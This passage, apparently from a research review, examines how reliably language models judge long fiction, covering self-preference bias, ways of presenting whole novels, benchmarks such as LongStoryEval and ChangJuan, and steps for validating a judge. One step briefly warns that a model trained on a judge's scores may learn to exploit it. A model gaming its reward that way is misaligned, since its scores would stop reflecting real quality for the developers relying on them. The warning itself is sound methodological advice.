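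Texts outside the judge's training data protect better against recognition. A developer could use manuscripts that have never been online, or novels published after the training data ends. New novels are easier to find, but a new book in a long-running series contains familiar characters, and the judge may recognise a well-known author's style in any book. Neither option reduces a judge's preference for prose written by models.

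Having a model paraphrase both texts removes differences in style. Żatuchin reports that this reduced self-preference by a third to a half in Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025). It is a poor remedy for fiction because the prose is part of what the judge should assess, and paraphrasing replaces the human author's prose with a model's. Paraphrasing could still be used to test for bias. If a judge scores a model's paraphrase of a human story higher than the original, but readers like it no better, the judge is probably rewarding the model's style.

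Yang and colleagues instead had judges pick a winner on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and the answer that won the most criteria won overall. This reduced the measured self-preference by 31.5% on average. The benefit is less certain for fiction, because a judge biased towards a certain style can reward it under every criterion, as EQ-Bench's judge seemed to do with ornate metaphors.

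A developer who wants to compare models with human authors can also measure the bias and subtract it. This requires readers and the judge to score the same human and model stories. If the judge's scores put the models 0.3 points further ahead of the human writers than readers' scores do, the developer subtracts 0.3 from each model's score. The correction fails when most scores are at the top of the scale, as Llama-3.3's were.

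Measuring the bias precisely enough is also expensive for long fiction. The 441 ratings of very short stories had a margin of error of about 0.3 points on most qualities, as large as the correction in this example. At $90 each, 441 readings of average-length novels would cost about $40,000. Halving the margin would take roughly four times as many books and readings, which would cost about $160,000.

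## Getting a whole novel in front of the judge

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For most 2024 models, the limit was 128,000 tokens. The average novel in Yang and Jin's collection barely fits, at 121,000 tokens, and the longest is three times the limit. Yang and Jin compared four ways of presenting a book to a judge. Their best prompted judge ranked only 58% of pairs of novels in the same order as readers did, compared with 64% for a small trained judge.

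### The books and reviews in LongStoryEval

Yang and Jin's dataset, LongStoryEval, contains 600 novels published between the start of 2024 and January 2025. The training data of the models they tested ended in 2023, so the models could not have been trained on the books' reviews. Yang and Jin collected each novel's average rating on Goodreads, where readers give books one to five stars, and 340,000 written reviews in total. They bought electronic copies of the books but can release only summaries because of copyright.

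The judging criteria come from the reviews. DeepSeek-v2.5 reorganised each review under the aspects the reviewer had mentioned, such as pacing or character growth. If the new version shared less than 40% of its words with the original, GPT-4o tried again, and the researchers dropped the review if that failed too. They then merged more than 1,000 aspect labels into eight criteria. Five concern the book: plot and structure, characters, writing and language, world-building and setting, and themes. The other three concern the reader's experience: emotional impact, enjoyment and engagement, and whether the book met expectations.

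Yang and Jin kept 150 of the books for testing. These books' ratings range from 2.90 to 4.62 stars, but half fall between 3.60 and 4.06, and five are exactly 3.69, by a count from the published list. Many pairs in the test therefore compare books that readers rated almost equally.

### Four ways to present a book

The simplest method, one pass, gives the judge the entire book in a single prompt. This leaves nothing out, but the model has to find the details that matter among about 90,000 words. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v2.5 tended to write generic critiques that missed the story's particulars, even when prompted to summarise it first.

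Another method is to score each chapter and average the scores. The judge gets each chapter along with the book's title, genres, premise and a plot summary of the earlier chapters. It sees every sentence, but never the whole book at once. A chapter that plants a clue may seem pointless if the judge hasn't been shown what the clue leads to. Averaging also gives every chapter the same weight. If 39 chapters score 80 out of 100 and the last scores 20, the book gets 78.5, although the ending might have ruined it for a reader.

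The judge can instead review and score the novel after the first chapter and revise its assessment after each later one. This is closer to how people read, but each step is harder for the model, which has to understand the new chapter and also decide how it changes the previous reviews and scores. Errors build up over many revisions. Yang and Jin also found that a judge that rated the opening chapters highly seldom changed its assessment much when later chapters had problems, and one that rated them poorly was just as unlikely to change.

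In the summary method, a model reads the book once, chapter by chapter, updating a plot summary of up to 1,000 words and short profiles of the main characters. The judge scores the book from these and a few excerpts that show the writing style. For a 90,000-word novel, the plot summary is about one-ninetieth of the original length. It can convey the events and the order in which the author tells them, but very little of the suspense, dialogue or humour, so a dull thriller and a gripping one may have similar summaries. The model that writes the summary may also inadvertently hide a plot hole.

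### How well each method matched readers

The table gives Kendall's tau between the judge's overall scores and the Goodreads averages, with GPT-4o's results also converted to pair accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o, tau | GPT-4o, pair accuracy | DeepSeek-v2.5, tau | Llama 3.1 8B, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (shorter books only) | 0.055 | 53% | 0.048 | not tested |
| Chapter scores averaged | 0.152 | 58% | 0.151 | 0.116 |
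| Updated chapter by chapter | 0.109 | 55% | 0.116 | 0.067 |
| Summary and excerpts | 0.134 | 57% | 0.144 | 0.124 |

Yang and Jin call these system-level correlations, but each item in the ranking is a single book, so they measure agreement about individual stories.

With 150 books, chance alone moves tau by a noticeable amount. If a judge's scores had no relation to the ratings, the standard error of tau over n books would be

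√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

For n = 150 the standard error is 0.055, so the margin of error is about ±0.11. GPT-4o's results for chapters, updating and summaries differ by at most 0.043, less than one standard error, which is too little to tell which of the three is best. Comparisons between the methods are somewhat more precise because they all scored the same books, but probably not precise enough to separate results this close.

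Updating did worse than both chapters and summaries with all six prompted models in the study, which is some evidence that it is weaker. The six results aren't independent, though, because a few unusual books could have affected all the models in the same way.

The one-pass result is even less certain. Yang and Jin could test only books that fit within 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words, and about half of the test books are that short. With 75 books, the standard error would be about 0.08. GPT-4o's result of 0.055 would then be compatible both with no ability and with the 0.152 it reached with the chapter-based method. A fair comparison would run all four methods on the same short books.

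The methods differ more clearly in cost than in accuracy. Yang and Jin had GPT-4o evaluate the test books five times, which cost $94 with summaries, $416 with chapters and $499 with updating. The summary method is cheaper because it needs the full text only once, and all five evaluations can reuse the summary. For 150 books, the summary method works out to 63 cents a book, compared with about $90 to pay one person to read it. The published token counts are too low for five full readings of 150 novels, so the cost per book is uncertain, but the summary method should still be several times cheaper than the other two.

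Using a smaller model to write the summaries may reduce accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.134 to 0.101 and DeepSeek's from 0.144 to 0.108. Keeping a separate summary of every chapter raised the original values slightly, to 0.149 and 0.151. Yang and Jin consider none of these changes significant, and all are smaller than the standard error.

Yang and Jin also compared the judges' scores on single criteria with the overall ratings, and concluded that, among the qualities of the book itself, plot and characters influence readers most and writing and world-building least. But a judge that is bad at assessing prose would also give writing scores unrelated to the ratings, however much readers care about writing. With the summary method, the tau between GPT-4o's writing scores and the ratings was only 0.045, when GPT-4o had seen just a few paragraphs of the prose.

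### How NovelCritique learned from reviews

NovelCritique is a judge that uses the summary method and is built on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Yang and Jin trained it on 176,000 reviews of the 450 books outside the test set. For each review, the model received the book's title, genres, premise, summary and excerpts, and learned to produce the reviewer's comments on each criterion, then an overall assessment and a score.

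Reviews give a distorted picture of what readers think, because people with moderate opinions are less likely to write them. On average, there were 31 reviews for every 100 ratings at one star, 22 at two stars, 17 at three, 19 at four and 22 at five. Suppose 1,000 people rate a book, and 100 give it one star, 150 two, 300 three, 300 four and 150 five. At those rates they would write about 205 reviews, and about 31 of them (15%) would come from one-star readers, who make up 10% of the raters.

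To correct this, Yang and Jin removed reviews until each book's reviews had the same mix of stars as its ratings. In the example, three-star readers are the least likely to write a review, so the number of three-star reviews limits how many other reviews can be kept. Keeping all 51 of them means keeping about 17 one-star, 26 two-star, 51 four-star and 26 five-star reviews.

They also adjusted each score for the habits of the person who gave it:

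adjusted score = (score − reader's mean) / reader's standard deviation × site's standard deviation + site's mean

Suppose ratings across the site have a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 0.9. A strict reader with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 gives a book four stars. That is one standard deviation above her mean, so the adjustment raises her rating to 4.8. A generous reader with a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 also gives the book four stars, and his rating drops to 2.8. This makes the ratings more comparable, but it treats every high average as leniency, so a reader who is good at choosing books she will love would have her ratings marked down too. The adjustment applies only to training, and the test uses ordinary Goodreads averages.

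NovelCritique reached a tau of 0.277, which means it put about 64% of pairs in the right order. Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning, using the same method, reached 0.124, or 56%. The gain of 0.153 is about twice its standard error, which would be 0.078 if the sampling errors of the two results were independent. The gain is probably real, since testing both models on the same books should make the comparison more precise. NovelCritique's lead of 0.125 over GPT-4o's chapter scores is less certain. Yang and Jin report that reorganising the reviews, correcting their mix of star ratings and adjusting the scores each contributed to the result.

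### Unstable and generous scores

GPT-4o and the other commercial models gave noticeably different scores when they judged the same book again, even at temperature zero. Yang and Jin therefore averaged five runs, which would reduce independent errors to about 45% of their size. They suspect that long inputs cause the variation, because a model may focus on different minor details each time, and they note that scores for short stories vary less. If all five runs use the same summary, though, averaging can't correct its mistakes, such as leaving out the twist.

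The prompted judges also praised books that readers disliked. Readers gave Melissa Marr's *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 stars, the joint lowest in the test set. Llama 3.1 8B gave it 3.5 for plot, 4.0 for characters and 3.5 for meeting expectations. Its comments, such as "well-structured and engaging", could describe almost any competent novel. Readers gave Nora Roberts's *Mind Games* 4.35, and Llama gave it 4.0, 4.1 and 4.0. The readers' averages for the two books differ by 1.45 stars, but Llama's averages over the three criteria differ by only 0.37. NovelCritique gave *Remedial Magic* 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 and *Mind Games* 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, an average difference of 1.33. Yang and Jin chose these two books as illustrations, so the contrast may be larger than usual.

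Asking the models for both advantages and disadvantages did not solve the problem, because it made them too critical. A designer can correct scores that are all too high or too low by adding or subtracting a constant, but that won't help if the judge finds roughly the same number of faults in every book.

Generous scoring does little harm to a ranking if it raises every score equally. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a study of a system for writing long fiction, a judge scored 15 generated stories 5.71 points higher than human readers did on a 100-point scale. Its average scores still ranked the three writing methods in the same order as the readers' scores, because it overrated all three by similar amounts (5.0 to 6.4 points). For individual stories, the correlation between the judge's scores and the readers' was 0.55 overall and 0.38 for style and creativity. With only 15 stories,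 the overall correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.83.

### What a judge could guess without reading

A Goodreads average depends on who chooses to read a book as well as on how good it is. J. D. Robb's *Random in Death* and John Sandford's *Toxic Prey*, both late volumes in long-running crime series, average 4.47 and 4.42. Most people who disliked the early volumes will have stopped before reaching these, so fans give most of the ratings.

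The judges knew each book's title, genres and premise, and Yang and Jin did not test what they could predict from these alone. Their list of test books allows a rough check. Suppose a program ranks books only by their first listed genre, with historical novels at the top, thrillers, horror and science fiction at the bottom, and everything else in between. It picks at random between two books in the same group. This program would get about 58% of pairs right, the same as GPT-4o after reading every chapter. The comparison favors the program because its genre order comes from the test ratings. A fair version would learn the order from the 450 training books and would probably do somewhat worse.

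Length predicts the ratings about as well. When one book in a pair has more than 100,000 words and the other doesn't, the longer one has the higher rating 65% of the time. A program that used only this rule and guessed at random on the remaining pairs would be right on 57% of all pairs. Longer novels may be better, or established authors and popular series may produce longer books. Either way, the prompted judges agree with readers no more often than a rule based on word count can, so their agreement isn't good evidence that they detected quality in the text. The one-pass judges may also have been at a disadvantage because they saw only the shorter books, which gave them less variation in length to exploit.

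NovelCritique's 64% is harder to explain this way, but the same doubt applies. Its training data included each book's genres and premise along with the scores from 176,000 Goodreads reviews, so it could have learned which kinds of book attract generous readers. To find out how much it learned from the story, researchers would need to train a second version without the summaries and excerpts and compare the two.

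*ChangJuan* (Yang, Wang and Jin, 2026) ran a test of this kind on Chinese novels, although with prompted judges. It compared two models' judgments from each book's title and premise alone with their judgments when they also had a summary and excerpts. With the added material, GPT-5's tau with readers' ratings rose from 0.209 to 0.456, and DeepSeek-Chat's from 0.246 to 0.417. Pair accuracy rose from 60% to 73% for GPT-5 and from 62% to 71% for DeepSeek-Chat. The two title-and-premise tau figures may be swapped in the published table, because GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-Chat on Spearman's correlation (0.362 to 0.295). In either case, the title and premise alone were enough for about half of the agreement with readers that the judges reached with the summary and excerpts.

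Yang and colleagues ran this test to check whether the models remembered the books, and they take the drop in agreement as a sign that memory was only a minor problem. The result is equally useful as a baseline. A model can legitimately infer some of a novel's quality from its premise, since an original idea is part of a good novel. But a judge of manuscripts also needs to assess how well the idea is executed, which the premise doesn't show.

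### Whole-book judging with newer models

*ChangJuan* comes closest to repeating LongStoryEval with newer judges. It contains 300 Chinese novels that average 292,000 tokens, with ratings from the review site Douban. The 90 test books came out within the previous two years.

Yang and colleagues changed the summary method. A model first summarises each section of the book in detail, with short chapters combined and very long ones divided at about 8,000 tokens. It then compresses these summaries into one of about 4,000 tokens. It also picks three excerpts, from the beginning, middle and end, that show different sides of the author's style. The judge must give more weight to the criteria that matter in the book's genre, such as world-building in historical fiction. For ten of the books, people who had recently read them found 93.8% of the summary sentences accurate.

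Agreement with readers was much higher than in the English study, but newer models don't seem to be the main reason. GPT-4o reached 0.401 here, compared with 0.134 on English novels with summaries. GPT-5 led it by 0.055, which is less than the standard error of 0.072 for 90 books. The new summaries don't explain much of the gain either, since GPT-5 still reached 0.432 with the older kind. It reached 0.403 without the instruction about genre. The remaining differences include the language, the books and the habits of the two sites' readers, and the two studies don't show how much each one matters.

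Reading the chapters again gave no clear advantage. GPT-5 had a tau of 0.437 with averaged section scores and 0.456 with the new summaries, while DeepSeek-Chat had 0.428 and 0.425. When the researchers skipped the final compression, which left the summaries longer, DeepSeek-Chat fell to 0.352 but GPT-5 rose slightly, to 0.467. GPT-5 may therefore be better at using a long input, which would matter for reading a book in one pass.

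Yang and colleagues trained a judge, CLEM, from Qwen3-8B, using points that several readers had made, sorted into strengths and weaknesses, rather than individual reviews. Training raised its tau from 0.248 to 0.341, which means it ordered 67% of pairs correctly instead of 62%, but it did not beat the best prompted judges. NovelCritique's lead over commercial models may therefore not hold for other books or stronger competitors.

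Yang and colleagues leave one-pass judging to future work, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the LongStoryEval test with the long-context models of 2026. Context length is no longer an obstacle, since some models now accept a million tokens, enough for eight average novels. A bigger problem is that the LongStoryEval books are now two years old, and a current model may have been trained on their reviews. Yang and Jin made a version that replaces the names of characters and places, but it contains summaries, so it can't be used to test a judge on the full text. A new test would need recent novels and a run in which the model gets only the title and premise, to detect what it learned about the books in training.

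Results on other long inputs are encouraging but indirect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had judges choose between two responses on 243 items with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 was right on about 81% without reasoning and 83% with it. Two smaller specialised judges were right on more than 70% of the items they could answer, but scored zero on the longest items because their context windows held only 32,000 tokens. The tasks were general, and only 17 items were in the longest group, which were still about half as long as an average novel. The judges also assessed responses to a long text rather than the text itself.

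### Judging a book from samples

Some researchers judge only part of a novel. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) scores only the first chapter. Gemma 4 31B extracts features such as the characters' goals, the obstacles and the questions left open, mostly from the first twelve paragraphs. Fixed rules then decide whether the chapter passes each test. By these rules, the researchers' own model left a mystery unresolved in 32.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for GPT-5.5. The rules make it clear why a chapter passed or failed, but they also reflect one view of how a novel should open.

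An opening is an especially poor sample of a novel by a language model. In *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate long fiction by humans, models and the two together, in English and Chinese. The models' stories tended to start well and end badly, so a judge that saw only the first chapter would overrate them. Wang and colleagues used ten measures at three levels, from the whole work down to fine detail. When they assigned different models to judge different levels, the models' scores correlated moderately with people's.

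*From Personas to Plot* (2026) also scores stories at three levels. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each assess the whole story, five random sections and five random sentences, and the final score averages the three levels. Random samples avoid the bias towards openings, but they can miss a serious flaw. In a novel of 40 chapters, five random chapters would include a single bad chapter only 12.5% of the time. A third of the novel's score would also depend on just five sentences, which are a tiny sample of its prose.

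People also struggle to judge a book from samples. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), annotators assessed ten books, each written by a different model, by answering questions on five passages and then on the whole book. The study's generated books average 49,000 words. Agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of the task and the length of the books, which made the story hard to follow.

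## Whether reliability falls as the text grows

No published study appears to have compared a judge's agreement with readers on short stories, novellas and novels of the same kind. The nearest evidence is mixed. Judges of creative writing up to about the length of a chapter were no less accurate on the longer texts, but models became much worse at spotting plot holes when stories grew from 700 words to 2,700.

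### What would show a decline

To show that length makes a judge less reliable, a researcher would have to test the same judge on the same kind of fiction at several lengths, and compare its verdicts with those of the same kind of readers each time. The pairs of texts would also need to be about equally hard to tell apart in quality at each length.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% on Reddit stories and GPT-4o's 58% on novels do not show that reliability falls with length, because the models and the tests also differ. Claude compared two stories, while GPT-4o scored each book alone. Reddit users voted on amateur stories, and Goodreads readers rated published novels that they had chosen to read. LitBench kept only pairs with a clear gap in votes, whereas many of the test novels in LongStoryEval have almost equal ratings.

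Smaller differences in quality between the novels could by themselves explain the lower accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% accuracy corresponds to a gap in strength of 0.99 and 58% to a gap of 0.32. If the gaps between novels were typically a third as large as those between the Reddit stories, the same judge's accuracy would drop from 73% to 58% even if length had no effect.

Comparing a different set of studies suggests that reliability does not fall with length, though this comparison is no better as evidence than one that suggests it does. GPT-5 ordered 73% of pairs correctly on the Chinese novels in *ChangJuan*, which average 292,000 tokens. That matches the best prompted judge's score on Reddit stories of 550 words.

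### Accuracy by length in LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench because most earlier tests of judges used answers of a few hundred tokens. The texts in LongJudgeBench average 9,250 tokens and come from six datasets, in which people with relevant training had scored, ranked or compared them. The researchers tested seven models, one of them with and without a thinking mode. Each model judged with a plain prompt, then with a rubric, a reference text or both where these were available. Accuracy averaged 56% across all the combinations.

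On creative writing, judges averaged 57.7% without the rubric and 57.8% with it. Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 63.9%, with thinking and no rubric.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by dividing each dataset into four equal groups by length and using four of the judges without a rubric or reference. The last column of this table gives the result. The accuracy figures are averages over all eight judges with the plain prompt, calculated from the published scores.

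| Texts | Mean tokens | Average accuracy | Change from short to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that leads to a final answer | 3,053 | 55% | Falls |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 58% | No fall, and a rise for some judges |
| Medical reviews | 4,764 | 52% | No clear pattern |
| Research reports with original layout | 10,131 | 42% | Falls |
| Research reports in plain text | 18,013 | 55% | Highest in the second quarter |
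| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | 56% | Falls |

Judges were about as accurate on the surveys as on creative texts an eighth as long. The tasks are very different, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Reddit stories and novels. The last column is better evidence because it compares texts of the same type.

For creative writing, however, the test is too small to rule out a decline. The benchmark's 526 creative instances are 263 pairs, each shown in both orders. When the pairs are split into quarters by length, each quarter has about 66 pairs and a margin of error of up to 12 points. The difference between two quarters has a margin of up to 17 points, so the test could easily miss a real fall of ten points between the shortest and longest texts. The four judges also read the same pairs, so their results are not four independent tests.

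Genre may change along with length, since the pairs aren't all fiction and the shorter quarters probably contain more poems and advertisements. Length bias could also hide a decline in reliability. The English texts that annotators preferred in WritingPreferenceBench tended to be longer, so if the gap in length is widest among the longest pairs, a judge that favours longer texts would be right more often there without judging quality any better.

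Even the longest quarter is a long way from a novel. The median creative text has 2,179 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words.

The declines on other texts also need some caution. There are only 41 survey topics, about ten in each quarter. Some judges also failed because the input was too long for their context window, and these failures count as wrong answers. The four surveys on a topic total 115,000 tokens on average, close to the limit of many 2024 models. These failures lower accuracy on long texts, but a model with a larger window would avoid them.

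One of their examples suggests how length might mislead a judge of fiction. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. The 12,000-token answer included a great deal of general background but only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A novel with many detailed scenes but a central conflict that never develops could score too high for the same reason.

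### When readers agree less about longer texts

A judge's accuracy can also fall because readers agree less with one another. Suppose each reader picks the majority's favourite with probability p, and the judge picks it with probability j. The judge then agrees with a single reader on this share of pairs:

jp + (1 − j)(1 − p)

If two readers agree on 80% of pairs of short stories but only 65% of pairs of novels, p is about 0.89 for the stories and 0.77 for the novels. A judge with a j of 0.82 in both cases would agree with a reader on 75% of the story pairs and 68% of the novel pairs. Its agreement with readers drops by seven points even though it picks the favourite equally often.

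In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement at two lengths, although their judge had a narrower task than rating stories. They estimate a story's tension from how hard its ending is to predict. At points throughout the story, one model writes 100 predictions of the ending, and a small judge, Qwen3-8B, decides whether each matches the real ending. The more predictions are wrong, the higher the tension score.

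Three experts in the humanities labelled 600 predictions for six model-written stories to check the judge. Two experts labelled each prediction. Three of the stories had about 1,000 words, and the other three had 2,200 to 2,700.

| | Short stories | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions on which both experts agreed | 233 of 300 | 190 of 300 |
| Kappa between experts | 0.457 | 0.272 |
| Kappa between judge and experts | 0.289 | 0.378 |

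The judge seems to improve with length, but its kappa covers only the predictions on which both experts agreed. This excludes 37% of the predictions for the long stories and 22% for the short ones, and the excluded predictions are probably the hardest. The remaining long-story predictions may therefore have been easier to judge. With only three stories at each length, the difference of 0.09 could also be due to chance.

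Sui and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's kappa with the human kappa. If both are low, the task is probably hard, but a low kappa for the judge and a high one for people suggests a weakness in the judge. By this rule, the judge's weakness was on the short stories.

Another of their breakdowns suggests that length was not the main difficulty. The judge reads only the part of the story that follows the prediction, so it has the most text to check when the prediction comes early. Yet its kappa was higher for predictions made in the first 35% of a story (0.422) than for those made after the 65% mark (0.271). The experts, by contrast, agreed with each other more on the late predictions (0.495) than on the early ones (0.428).

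These texts were still short, and the researchers make no claims about stories longer than 5,000 words. The weak agreement between annotators in *Who Wrote the Book?* suggests that the human ceiling may be much lower for whole books. Showing that reliability falls with length therefore requires measuring that ceiling at each length.

### Following the plot of a long book

Another approach is to test whether a model understands a long story well enough to judge it. Fiction.liveBench does this with stories from Fiction.live, a site for creative writers. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories. To answer them, a model must understand what the characters know, the order of events and what the text only implies. Each story comes in several versions, from one that keeps little more than the necessary details up to the original. The questions stay the same while the text gets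 longer, which is close to the design a test of judges would need.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to score 100% at 128,000 tokens, slightly longer than the average novel in Yang and Jin's collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark*. In another report, The Decoder described the two models as about equal up to that length. At 192,000 tokens, near the limit of its context window, o3's score dropped sharply, while a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady. One question is worth almost three points on this test, so small differences mean little. Both models are more than a year old, and their successors may stay reliable on longer texts.

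Results had been much worse a year earlier. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark of paired claims about recent novels, one true and one false. A model reads the book and labels each claim. According to the benchmark's web page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the model gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Guessing would therefore score 25%. Human readers found the task easy, but GPT-4o, the best of the ten models in the original study, scored 55.8%. If its errors were independent, it would have labeled about 75% of single claims correctly.

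The models did better when one sentence was enough to judge a claim than when they had to draw on the whole book, and they had particular trouble with speculative fiction with a lot of world-building. Their explanations were often wrong even when they labeled the claim correctly. GPT-4o was also among the judges that did badly in LongStoryEval when reading entire novels in one pass, and weak comprehension may be part of the reason.

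Some later tests are harder to pass by finding one sentence. In PRELUDE (2025), a model reads an invented account of a character's earlier life and decides whether it is consistent with the original book. The account isn't in the book, so the model has to check it against the whole story.

*NarrativeWorldBench* uses audio dramas with story arcs of 200 to 800 episodes. The leading commercial models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented plot beats, but their scores fell by 0.20 at a horizon of 200 episodes. This is evidence of a decline with length on one kind of fiction, though connecting events so far apart may also be harder in itself.

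### Finding plot holes and contradictions

Plot holes test more clearly what a judge notices, because researchers can put them into a story and know where they are. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) did this in *Finding Flawed Fictions* with a program that extracts a fact from a story's first act and has a model rewrite the story as if the fact were false. It then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, if the first act says that a king is blind, he might read a letter in the third. People checked that each contradiction was real. About half the stories in the test had no planted error, so guessing gives roughly 50% accuracy.

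| Model | Accuracy, stories averaging 731 words | Accuracy, stories averaging 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 54% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20-point drop is well outside the margin of error of about eight points. But the longer stories are all fairy tales, while the shorter ones also include myths, legends and historical fiction. People scored 76% on a sample of the shorter stories, and the study has no human score for the longer ones. People might also have done worse on the longer stories, since their mistakes mostly came from overlooking details.

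The models made a different kind of mistake, reporting contradictions when a character was bluffing or when something magical happened in a fairy tale. A judge that makes this mistake might mark down a novel for having an unreliable narrator. More reasoning didn't solve the problem. On the longer stories, o3-mini scored 56% with medium reasoning effort and 45% with high effort.

The study also shows a risk in judging a book from its summary. Ahuja and colleagues asked models to summarise 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words, then checked the originals and summaries with their best contradiction detector. It flagged contradictions in 31% of the originals and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, which had the lowest rate of any model's summaries. In one tale, a dragon sleeps for a year until his brothers wake him, then chases the prince. One summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince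 while still asleep. A judge that read only this summary would attribute the summariser's mistake to the author. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the detector is less accurate on long stories and may have missed more contradictions in the originals.

Later work uses longer stories. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, which has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and a model-based checker for 19 types of contradiction. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words.

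Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found that the error rate, meaning the number of contradictions a judge finds per word, is misleading for longer stories. When the judge read a whole story, the rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. If the judge found ten contradictions in a 20,000-word story, it would find about 15 at 50,000 words and 18 at 100,000, whereas a constant rate would produce 25 and 50.

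Wan and Chen think the fall occurs because the judge can't list every contradiction in so long a text, not because the writing is better. This is the most direct evidence that a judge misses more as a story approaches the length of a novel. Nobody planted these errors, though, so the true number is unknown. Part of the fall could also come from the scoring, because one version counts each type of contradiction only once, and later contradictions in a long story are less likely to be of a new type.

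Their solution is to put a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. In a 100,000-word story with 40 chapters, for example, it checks the last four chapters against everything before them. This keeps the number of possible errors similar at every length, but the judge still has to search a much longer text for the conflicting detail. If it reports no more errors at 100,000 words than at 10,000, the writing may be equally consistent, or the judge may be missing conflicts between the passages that are furthest apart.

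The same method could cover a whole novel by moving the marker forward 10,000 words at a time. A 100,000-word book would need ten passes, each running from the beginning to the marker's new position. Together, they add up to five and a half full readings. ConStory-Bench checks its five categories of error separately, which would raise the total to more than 27.

### Why understanding a story is not enough

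A judge has to follow the whole story to reach any verdict that depends on it. For example, it can't tell whether the solution in chapter 30 is fair if it hasn't retained the clue from chapter 2. But on the LongStoryEval novels, a rule based on word count did about as well as GPT-4o at matching readers' judgments, so modest agreement with readers doesn't by itself show that a judge followed the plot.

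A judge that follows the plot may still misjudge how much a flaw matters. Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in two different places, as Ahuja and colleagues mention, but the Sherlock Holmes stories are still classics. A judge that subtracted a point for every inconsistency would penalise them for something most readers ignore. It could also give a high score to a dull book with no contradictions.

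In LongJudgeBench, judges did much better at checking reasoning against a known answer than at judging creative writing. When they had to decide whether a piece of reasoning reached the right answer, giving them that answer raised average accuracy from 55% to 82%. For creative writing, Chen and colleagues had no suitable reference to give. Capable models should have little trouble following a text of 3,500 tokens, yet they agreed with the annotators on fewer than 60% of pairs. The main problem at that length is probably a difference in taste, or disagreement among readers, rather than poor comprehension.

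Sui and colleagues found another result that is unlikely to be explained by difficulty following a long text. They had Claude Sonnet 4 score stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words with EQ-Bench's rubric. Stories by GPT-5.2 averaged 84.3 out of 100, and those from *The New Yorker* averaged 78.6. GPT-5.2 also led on the eight criteria most closely related to tension, 83.9 to 78.4.

The researchers' own measure gave the opposite order. In the last fifth of a *New Yorker* story, 61% of the predicted endings were still wrong, compared with 22% for stories by ten leading models. Incoherent stories are also hard to predict, so this measure doesn't establish quality, and no readers compared these stories. But the experts in *Art or Artifice?* strongly preferred *The New Yorker*'s fiction to that of older models. If expert readers still prefer it, Claude's ranking is wrong on stories that take about ten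 minutes to read.

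## Testing a judge before relying on its scores

A judge's accuracy depends on the texts, the readers and the prompt, so a developer can't safely borrow an accuracy figure from someone else's study. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) object in *LLJ Cards*, their guidelines for using language models as judges, that users often borrow such figures and assume that a judge that worked on one task will work on another.

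### The order of the steps

1. State the decision that the scores will serve. A ranking of models can tolerate random errors on single stories, but a choice between two drafts can't. If the scores will be a training reward, readers should also compare the model's stories from before and after a trial run, in case it learns to exploit the judge.
2. Collect verdicts from the readers whose taste matters, on texts of the same kind and length. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a random sample plus some deliberately hard cases. Only the random sample gives a fair estimate of accuracy.
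3. Have a second reader judge some of the same pairs, to measure the human ceiling. A hundred such pairs fix it to within eight or nine percentage points.
4. Set the pass mark.
5. Run the judge several times on each pair, in both orders.
6. Check its accuracy separately on length-balanced pairs and on writers outside its own model family, including people.

The developer sets the pass mark before seeing the results, because otherwise they could keep trying versions of the judge until one seemed good enough. Suppose someone tries ten prompts on the same 300 pairs, and each has a true accuracy of 68%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 72% on average, just by luck. Prompts for the same model make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but choosing the prompt on one set of pairs and testing it on another corrects for it in either case.

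### How many pairs a test needs

The judge in the earlier example was right on 204 of 300 pairs, or 68%. The 95% interval is

0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 300) = 0.68 ± 0.053

or roughly 63% to 73%. If the developer had required the whole interval to lie above 60%, the judge would pass. With a mark of 65%, it would fail. Its length-balanced accuracy of 62% has an interval of about 56% to 68%, so it does detect something besides length.

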